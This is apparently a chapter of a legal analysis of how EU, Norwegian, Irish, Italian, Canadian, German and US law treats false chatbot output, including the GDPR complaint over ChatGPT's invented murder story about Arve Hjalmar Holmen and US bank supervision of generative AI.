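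Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies could cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The AI Office could answer that breaking into another company's computers goes beyond testing.

None of these reports mentions questions about false output, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone so far. Its powers over accuracy are also indirect. It can fine a provider for reporting a false hallucination rate in response to a formal request, but Article 53 gives it no ground to fine a provider for having a high rate.

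### One chatbot, three uses

In the hypothetical cases below, a developer sells access to a general chatbot built on its own model, which is above the computation threshold. Articles 53 and 55 apply to the model in every case, and the differences between the cases come from how people use the chatbot.

Suppose a man at home asks a general chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, and it tells him this is always safe. The answer is false, because the combination can be harmful with some of these medicines, but nobody has a duty under the Act to make it accurate. The man has no duties as a deployer, since the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The developer is the chatbot's provider, but a general chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because someone asks it about health.

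This would change if the developer advertised the chatbot as a tool for diagnosing patients. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising, and the chatbot might then be a medical device. If medical device law required an outside body to assess it, the accuracy duty for high-risk systems would apply from August 2028. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk under Annex III, so the duty applies to it from December 2027.

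Next, a lawyer asks the chatbot to summarise a judgment for a client, and the summary names the wrong party as the winner. The lawyer's firm is a deployer because the use is professional, but the use is not high-risk. Annex III covers systems meant to help courts, not lawyers in private practice, research and interpret facts and law. It could therefore cover a system designed to summarise judgments for a judge. The lawyer's professional duties still apply, and the client may have a claim for negligence.

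Finally, a hospital recruiter pastes 60 applications into the chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. Selecting job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, so the accuracy duty will apply from 2 December 2027. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the developer's terms exclude recruitment, the hospital would very probably become the provider, responsible for accuracy tests, technical documentation, a risk management system and a declaration of conformity.

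The original developer normally has to help the new provider with information and technical access. The developer can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. If the developer instead advertises the chatbot for recruitment, it is itself the provider of a high-risk system. Cases are difficult when the advertising promises help with "any task" and the terms do not mention hiring, because the hospital could then argue that it used the product as intended.

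Article 50 requires the developer to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The man with the blood pressure tablets may therefore see a notice, but it does not have to include the chatbot's error rate or advice to ask a pharmacist. The rejected applicants never use the chatbot, so they will not see this notice, but the hospital will have to tell them separately that it uses a high-risk system.

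The developer must also mark generated text so that software can recognise it as artificial. A correct summary of the judgment would carry the same mark as the false one. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the law firm publishes the summary to inform people about a matter of public interest, it must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. This exception gives the firm a reason to have someone read the judgment.

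### Accuracy only where the use is high-risk

Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox*, the published version of the paper discussed earlier, that the Act requires accuracy where oversight already exists but not where people may need it most. Their examples of "legally unclassified" uses are summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and advising on health.

The example of CVs is wrong, since recruitment is in Annex III and the paper names employment as a high-risk area. Li and colleagues also wrote in an earlier version that the accuracy duty applied only to Annex III, but it also covers AI in Annex I products such as medical devices. The published version no longer contains this mistake. The criticism still holds for the man's question about ibuprofen and the lawyer's summary.

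They also think warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" work more as "liability shields" than as help for users. This seems right for a warning that appears under every answer, because it gives the man no more reason to distrust the answer about ibuprofen than one about the capital of France. A warning that appeared only when the model's confidence was low would be more useful, but Article 50 does not require one.

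The paper also objects that the Act uses computation as a proxy for risk, because larger models may have better safeguards and a small model can mislead people just as well. This objection is largely convincing for hallucination. The harm from false answers depends on how often a model is wrong, how many people use it and what they use it for, and the number of training operations measures none of these.

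Computation is a better guide to the four risks that the Code names, because a model needs considerable ability to help design a weapon or find flaws in software. A provider can also estimate computation before training ends, whereas nobody can count a model's users before its release. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission can designate a widely used model that falls below the threshold. The presumption is a reasonable way to find models that might be dangerous, but it is poorly suited to finding those that give the most false answers.

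Hallucination is not one of the Code's four named systemic risks, but the appendix explicitly includes it as a source of risk, so Li and colleagues' further claim that the Code's list omits it is only partly right. They could more accurately object that the Code requires providers to consider hallucination but lets them decide that it does not matter enough.

### When better accuracy breeds over-trust

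Li and colleagues' paper takes its title from the accuracy paradox, in which users check a chatbot less when it is more accurate. They suggest that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would cause serious problems in law or medicine, because users could not tell which answers were wrong. They cite a survey in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This is weak evidence for the paradox, since the workers described their own behaviour and the survey did not track them as their tools improved.

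A simple calculation shows when the paradox would occur. Suppose a new version of the chatbot cuts the share of false answers from 10% to 2%. Its users respond by checking less, and a check always finds the error. (The figures are invented.)

| User | Answers checked before | Answers checked after | False answers missed before | False answers missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at home | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
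| Office worker | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Careful lawyer | 95% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

The man never checked anything, so better accuracy can only help him. The office worker becomes much more careless but still misses fewer errors. Only the lawyer is worse off, because she used to catch nearly every error and now checks only half the answers. Even if users stop checking, they cannot miss more errors than before if the new error rate is lower than the share of all answers that were previously false and unnoticed. That share was 5% for the office worker, above the new error rate of 2%, but only 0.5% for the lawyer.

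The paradox is therefore mainly a problem for careful professionals. It is a good reason to keep requiring lawyers and doctors to check their sources, and perhaps to have companies plant known errors in test documents to see whether staff still notice them. It does not justify tolerating more false answers from a chatbot for the general public, and Li and colleagues do not propose that.

The Act does not require general chatbots to be accurate, so it would also be odd to blame it for this problem in them. Any pressure to be accurate comes from competition and benchmarks.

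### Computation spent on caution

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova raise a different problem with the threshold. They want general-purpose models to estimate the uncertainty of their answers, so that users can ignore doubtful ones or the system can withhold them. The standard methods described earlier need more computation. A developer that adds one just to make its model safer might push the model over 10²⁵ operations and take on the duties for systemic risk.

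Whether this happens depends on the method. Take the model from the earlier calculation, which needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations:

- An ensemble of five separately trained copies raises the total to 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold.
- Running one model many times for each question makes answers more expensive, but these runs happen after training, so they do not count towards a threshold for training.
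- Some methods use a single model and add about 10% to the computation. The total would then be at most 6.6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. These methods suit systems that sort inputs into categories better than systems that write text.

Training an ensemble of five pushes a model over the threshold only if it would otherwise need between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Smaller models would stay below the threshold, and the leading models are already above it. Few developers of models in that range would pay to train a large model five times, so cost is probably a bigger obstacle to ensembles than the law.

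The five copies also might not all count toward the total. Under recital 111 of the Act, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and a developer could argue that four of the copies exist only to reveal disagreement. But in the method that Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe, users receive the average of all five predictions, so every copy contributes to the output. The argument would be stronger if users received one copy's answer and the others only triggered warnings.

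So the dilemma is real but limited in scope. More generally, a count of operations does not distinguish computation that makes a model more powerful from computation that makes it more cautious. The Commission could solve this by stating that computation used only to estimate uncertainty is excluded from the count. Developers would then have to show that they had used that computation for nothing else.

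### Duties where the use is known

Defenders of the Act can argue that it assigns accuracy duties to the right parties. A developer does not know whether a customer will use its model to write poems or to select accountants. A company that builds a recruitment tool knows the task, can test the tool on real job applications and can decide which mistakes matter. On this view, the model's provider should supply information, and whoever decides how to use the model should ensure that it is good enough for that purpose.

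Li and colleagues' paper partly supports this. It proposes audits at several levels, an idea from earlier work on auditing language models. Before release, an audit of the model would examine its calibration, its tendency to hallucinate and whether it abstains when it should. Deployers would then examine how the finished application affects people in a particular setting. The deployers' check resembles the Act's approach, but the model audit would go further than Article 53 because every provider, including those below the threshold, would have to look for hallucination.

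The defence works well for the hospital and fairly well for the lawyer, who has professional duties and can read the judgment. It works badly for the man with the blood pressure tablets. He is the only person who knows exactly how he is using the chatbot, and he asked it because he did not know the answer. The Act leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, so he may have some protection there, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

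The developer also knows more about how its model is used than the argument assumes. A company that only rents out a model may know little about its customers' products, but one that runs a popular chatbot can study what people ask. The Code already requires signatories with systemic-risk models to report their models' past and expected uses to the AI Office. If many users ask about medicines, the developer could have pharmacists check its model's answers to a sample of these questions and publish the error rate, though the Act does not require this.

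## A false murder story and the data protection duty of accuracy

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office, asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply described a man from Trondheim whose sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. According to the reply, a court had convicted him of murdering both boys and trying to murder a third, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

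Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to a real one. A stranger who checked those details might well have believed the rest.

The EU AI Act sets no accuracy duty for a general chatbot, but the GDPR's accuracy rule covers information about identifiable people whatever the system's level of risk. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings data protection cases, relied on this rule in a complaint to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

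### What noyb asked for

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and the purpose of the processing affects what counts as inaccurate. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Under Article 15, they can ask for a copy of their data and any available information about its source.

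In its complaint, noyb (2025) formally relies only on Article 5(1)(d). It asks Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the story and to fine-tune its model (train it a little further) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a restriction on the use of his data during the investigation and suggests a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and received a template reply.

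According to noyb, OpenAI broke the accuracy rule because the story was false. But a false story doesn't by itself show a breach, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still make a mistake. The complaint would be stronger if it named a precaution that OpenAI had neglected. An obvious one would be for ChatGPT to decline to describe a private person for whom it had no source.

The rights to correction and access were more prominent in noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, which it filed in Austria in April 2024 for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could not block the date without blocking everything about him. He also asked what data OpenAI held about him and where it came from, but OpenAI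 did not tell him.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb replies that a company cannot cancel a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply. The reply is convincing in Holmen's case because, although a warning may help the person who reads a false story, Holmen cannot make his neighbours check it.

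### From Norway to Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop arrangement, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI has had a recognised establishment in Dublin since February 2024, so its lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

The Holmen complaint named OpenAI's American company as the respondent to try to keep the case out of Ireland. It argued that the real decisions about the model were made in the United States, while the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff. A LinkedIn search had found 22 employees in Dublin.

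The case still moved from Norway to Ireland. The last event on noyb's page about it is a 30 June 2025 update from the Irish DPC, by then the lead authority. The complaint remained pending twenty months after noyb filed it. The Austrian complaint also went to Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb.

Another complaint shows what kind of outcome the Data Protection Commission (DPC) may accept. Someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The DPC asked whether the complainant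 was satisfied, received no reply and closed the case.

Such a settlement would not help Holmen much, because searching the training data for his email address would not find a story that ChatGPT made up. Accuracy also does not seem to be the Data Protection Commission's main concern with AI. Its report on five years of supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate sections on subjects including transparency, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

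### No record to correct

If a bank has the wrong birthday for a customer, an employee can find the entry and change it. ChatGPT's model has no entry for Holmen. The murder story came from the same parameters that produce its answers about everyone else, so OpenAI cannot simply delete the part about him.

The quickest remedy is a filter. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how OpenAI puts a person's verified details on a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has since developed a way to block single details about public figures, which might have solved the birthday problem. It uses the blocklist only when it can confirm that the information relates to the person who asked, which is often impossible for people with common names. A filter also leaves the model unchanged, and noyb objects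 that the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as well as to data it shows users.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. OpenAI could train it to answer "I don't know" when someone asks about Holmen. But the false story might still appear in reply to a different question, such as one about murders in Trondheim. The model might also start refusing to answer questions about other people called Holmen.

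OpenAI could also train a new model without any text about Holmen, but this would be extremely expensive to do for one person. It also might not fix the error, because the murder story was probably never in the training data. Removing every mention of Holmen might make the model decline to answer, but if a few remained, it might still guess, as models did about obscure items in the HalluHard tests. OpenAI told the Canadian investigators that making an existing model unlearn specific personal information is not currently feasible.

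Web search can improve the answer without changing the model's parameters. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web for information about people. However, the underlying model might still generate a false story when search is off or finds nothing. OpenAI also uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default, so noyb fears that the false story could have become training data.

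Checking a correction takes more than one question because ChatGPT's answers vary. As with the furniture shop's test, a check can miss an error by chance. If ChatGPT still produces the murder story in 1% of its answers, someone who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. An order to produce accurate results about Holmen would therefore need to specify how many times OpenAI must ask and in what wordings.

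### Whether a model contains personal data

Data protection authorities disagree about whether the GDPR applies to the model itself or only to its inputs and outputs. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that language models do not store personal data. Training splits text into tokens, and the model retains only mathematical relationships between these fragments, which do not identify anyone on their own. On this view, Holmen has no right to have the model corrected, but he has rights over the output, because a finished sentence about him is personal data.

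One objection is that researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and addresses from language models. Hamburg's authority replied that such attacks usually take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a middle position in December 2024. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain that data from it, whether through an attack or ordinary questions. Authorities must assess this for each model.

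This dispute matters most when a model has memorised someone's real phone number. The murder story may not have existed anywhere until ChatGPT wrote it, so it is hard to argue that the model had stored it. But the dispute could still affect the remedy. If only the output counts, a filter that always worked would be enough. If the model itself contains inaccurate data about Holmen, as noyb suspects, OpenAI would have to change the model.

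### Whether a guess can be inaccurate

OpenAI's stronger defence concerns ChatGPT's purpose. The company told the Italian authority that it had never presented the chatbot as an accurate source of information, and that making a language model 100% accurate is technically impossible. One could add that a model's output is only a statistical guess about which words come next, rather than an assertion of fact.

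The UK's Information Commissioner's Office partly accepts the argument about purpose. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it distinguished the legal principle of accuracy from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system gets the right answer. It said that a model's purpose determines how accurate its output must be. For instance, a model that helps game designers invent plots may not need to be accurate, but one that summarises customers' complaints does. It also said that developers should tell users how accurate the model is and which uses it suits.

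The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, set up in 2023 to coordinate the national investigations, was stricter. In its May 2024 report, it accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to produce accurate information. But it considered users likely to take the output as accurate, including claims about people, and said OpenAI must therefore explain how unreliable the output can be. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the taskforce as adding that such transparency measures "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce did not specify what would be sufficient.

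A test based on purpose seems sensible, but it does not help OpenAI much here. The same text would have served its purpose if Holmen had asked for a crime story with himself as the villain, but he asked a factual question, and the reply contained ages, a date and a prison sentence. OpenAI has also weakened its argument by adding web search with cited sources, because people use such a tool to find facts.

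### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about people. One condition for lifting the ban was that OpenAI offer a tool for people to have inaccurate data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a form for erasure requests and objections, but said it was still researching how to make corrections.

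In November 2024 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined OpenAI €15 million. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) bases the fine on five failings other than false output, including the lack of an identified legal basis for training and an unreported data breach. The Garante sent the inaccuracy charge to the DPC without deciding it, because it considered the problem still ongoing when OpenAI's Dublin establishment gained recognition.

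The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to Ireland in February 2024, when the DPC became the lead authority. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections without examining the others, so it did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, criticises this reasoning. The Irish regulator may have no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, in which case no authority could punish them. This should not affect the accuracy charge, because the Garante had classified it as continuing. The Irish regulator can decide that charge but does not appear to have done so.

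The annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The article also credits the 2023 ban with quick changes to the product, including a privacy notice and a way for people to opt out of training. Regulators can evidently obtain such changes without a fine, but private negotiations do not produce a precedent that Holmen could cite.

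### Findings in Canada and injunctions in Germany

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had breached their accuracy rules with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models it has since retired. The company had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not assessed whether they gave accurate information about individuals. Its warnings were not prominent enough, and ChatGPT did not consistently provide sources users could check.

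This approach is more practical than noyb's, because a company can measure errors, disclose them and cite sources even if it cannot eliminate them. It would still need to measure errors about private people like Holmen. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that its new tests include biographies of "notable figures", but good results on those would be weak evidence of accuracy about private people, because models are trained on far more text about celebrities.

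German civil courts have acted faster. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaigning association Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from spreading this false claim through Grok's account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* dates the preliminary injunction to 23 September, less than seven weeks after the post.

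A Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 over false claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (PPC Land, 2026). Google was directly liable even though an algorithm had written the text, according to the legal commentary *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. In another case that month, a company's own chatbot had made false claims about medical specialist titles, which the court treated as an unlawful commercial practice, according to CMS.

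These cases used laws on reputation and unfair competition. Campact and the publishers could not have relied on the GDPR, because it protects only living people. An injunction also faces the same technical problem as a correction under the GDPR, because a filter may block one false sentence but the chatbot can still generate a different one.

### What compensation Holmen could get

A data protection authority can fine OpenAI but cannot award Holmen compensation, which he would have to seek in court. Article 82 of the GDPR allows claims for distress as well as financial loss. The CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Holmen told noyb that his greatest fear is that someone could read the story and believe it. He would have to prove this fear and its connection to a breach, and the amount might be small because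 nobody seems to have seen the story before he published it himself.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to Holmen's conversation but could cover future versions of ChatGPT.

The directive makes it easier to prove a claim about a complex product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or connection unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

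These rules help only people who have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. A man who loses his job because an employer believes a false murder story has no claim for his wages under the directive unless he has also suffered one of these kinds of damage. He might have a claim if the story caused depression diagnosed by a doctor.

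The directive's recitals add that information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the CJEU held in 2021 that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answer resembles the tip. A claimant could reply that the software is the product and that its defect is a tendency to invent facts. The man with the blood pressure tablets would also have to win this argument, but any injury the false answer caused him would at least be a kind of damage the directive covers.

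The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have suited Holmen better. It concerned claims under national law against companies at fault, which can cover a wider range of harm. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Holmen could have tried to rely on the GDPR's accuracy duty as that duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A claimant like Holmen who relies on fault must therefore meet the national rules of proof, which may mean showing which of OpenAI's choices led its model to produce the false murder story.

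## How US bank supervisors treat opaque and generative models

US bank supervisors expected banks to test their statistical models long before chatbots existed, because a bank that misjudges who will repay its loans can fail. Three federal agencies share this work: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Their examiners look for weaknesses before anyone complains, whereas a data protection authority often learns of a false output from the person harmed by it, as in Holmen's case.

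In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models and left generative AI out of the new version. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) partly addressed this omission with a framework for its examiners. Neither document is binding on banks, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

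### The 2011 guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their joint guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The input could include expert judgement, but the output had to be quantitative. A typical example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

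Under SR 11-7, a bank should subject its models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. Their main tool is validation, which has three parts.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict how many new borrowers will default within a year. Reviewers first assess the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design and data suit its purpose. They might ask why it gives more weight to a missed payment than to a recent change of address, or whether data from an economic boom can predict defaults in a recession.

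Once the model is in use, ongoing monitoring checks that it still works as intended and that new applicants resemble the people in the original data. Outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what actually happened. If 60 borrowers default instead of the expected 40, the model is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce more than 52 defaults only about one time in forty if the true rate were 4% and borrowers defaulted independently.

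A language model fits this scheme badly. Reviewers can ask whether it suits a task in general, but they cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. Staff have to check an answer about overdraft fees against the bank's list of fees, because later events won't confirm or refute it as they would a prediction. Such an answer arguably wasn't the output of a "model" under SR 11-7, because it is text and not a quantitative estimate. The same language model would have qualified as a "model" if the bank had used it to estimate the probability of default.

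### Generative AI left out of the 2026 revision

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

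According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the three parts of validation remain, but banks have more freedom in how they organise independent review. This could weaken effective challenge if a bank lets the developers' close colleagues review their models. It could also let a small bank check a handful of models without setting up a separate department.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". So it covers a statistical credit model whose parts reviewers can examine individually, but not a language model that nobody can fully explain. The agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about how banks use such systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

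The president of the American Bankers Association welcomed the revision, calling the changes "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Commentators disagreed about what the exclusion meant. In American Banker, the opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that the guidance left bankers to work out many questions about AI themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that the agencies had excluded generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and not necessarily because banks could leave it ungoverned.

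The OCC's next document supports the second reading.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November 2026, is a framework for examining banks' use of AI, mainly generative AI and agents. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees.

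| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may quote fees but not waive them |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is unfit for purpose | A customer pays an unexpected fee after a wrong answer |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | It has no access to the payment system |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager reviews its errors every week |
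| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Staff can switch it off and answer questions by phone |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Test records and an internal audit |

The framework illustrates how a bank may sort uses into risk tiers. The bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the amount of human oversight and how far the system acts on its own, rather than by the technology's sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

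By this logic, the fee chatbot would need more control than a drafting assistant, because customers act on its answers. A system that refuses mortgages would need even stricter control, because the bank can refund a fee, but an applicant may lose a house before anyone finds the mistake.

The factors in this assessment include explainability, whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An unexplainable model may therefore be acceptable for drafting memos but not for refusing mortgages.

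### Human review, testing and monitoring

The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. The second role requires both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

That practical ability depends on volume. If the chatbot gives 3,000 answers an hour and 1% are wrong, customers receive 30 wrong answers an hour. An employee who reads one answer a minute sees 60 of the 3,000, and on average fewer than one of those is wrong. She could switch the chatbot off but would see little reason to. The OCC lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a use needs.

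Morrison Foerster reports that some principles of model risk management may still be useful for generative AI, with adjustments for systems that change often, come from outside suppliers or give different answers to the same input. For the fee chatbot, this would mean asking each test question several times and retesting after every update.

The appropriate amount of testing depends on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, but these need different methods. If an AI agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, a test of 500 payments will probably miss the problem, so a limit on the size of payments may protect customers better than more testing.

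A bank may document what an AI system is and isn't for, who can use it, which data it can access, and when a person must review its output or suspend the system. It may do this before launch and again after any major change. An auditor can then check, for example, whether a tool the bank approved for drafting memos is now being used to answer customers.

The OCC thus judges false output mostly by its consequences. The fee chatbot's error rate matters because customers act on the answers, and the bank chooses how high that rate can be. The OCC acknowledges that AI's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that a bank has broken a rule, but it does not prescribe a technique for solving these problems.

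### What binds a bank

The OCC's framework creates no requirements. Banks don't even have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The April guidance on conventional models is not enforceable either, and the agencies state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

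An OCC rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, prevents examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. They may criticise specific practices that could harm consumers, weaken the bank or break the law, and may cite guidance as an example of good practice. An examiner could therefore object that the fee chatbot's wrong answers cost customers money, and point to monitoring as a remedy, but could not object just because nobody monitors the chatbot.

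Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it is not binding. A bank that knows which questions an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare answers, whatever the OCC says about self-assessment.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Together they give an applicant who is refused credit the right to know why. The lender must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. She can sue a lender that breaks these rules.

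The reasons a lender gives for its decision must be specific and must be the principal ones. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

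Finding the reasons for a denial is fairly simple with a conventional scoring model. If a bank requires 70 points and an applicant scores 46, for example, the commentary allows the bank to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
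|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 26 | 6 | 35 | 15 |
| Debt relative to income | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Age of bank account | 4 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 72 | 26 | 78 | 32 |

If the bank gives two reasons and compares the applicant with people who just passed, it will name her debt and the age of her account. If it compares her with all applicants, it will name her payment record and debt. The choice of reference changes the explanation, as it does in feature attribution. Giving a third reason would remove most of the difference here, because her payment record would then appear on both lists.

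The commentary requires less than the CJEU did in the phone contract case. The lender must name a factor such as "length of residence", but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

### Why the method fails for a language model

Suppose the bank gives a language model the whole application, including bank statements and a letter from the applicant's employer, and has it approve or refuse the loan. The model doesn't assign points to a list of factors, so the bank has no points to subtract from an average.

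A model refuses a loan and gives high debt as the reason. To check this, staff run the same application 20 times and get 14 refusals. They then halve the debt in the file and again get 14 refusals in 20 runs, so debt was probably not the main reason. When they remove the employer's letter, the refusals fall to three.

The employer's letter clearly matters, but citing it is hardly a specific reason. The model may have reacted to the word "temporary", the employer's name or an odd turn of phrase, and the bank would have to test each possibility separately. It would also have to explain why the original application passed six times out of 20. The refusal was partly due to chance, which lenders would not want to tell an applicant. Holding the software's random choices constant would make the result repeatable but would not make the reason any clearer.

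A bank can avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract facts, as in the hiring example, and leaving the decision to a conventional scoring model. But a false output can still cause a refusal. If the language model misreads an applicant's monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500, the notice may truthfully say that the bank considered her income too low. She might suspect a mistake, but Regulation B does not require the notice to state the figure the bank used. A lender could include that figure at almost no cost, which would let her catch the error.

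The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed complex algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. It also warned that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to check that those methods are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it does not reflect the real one.

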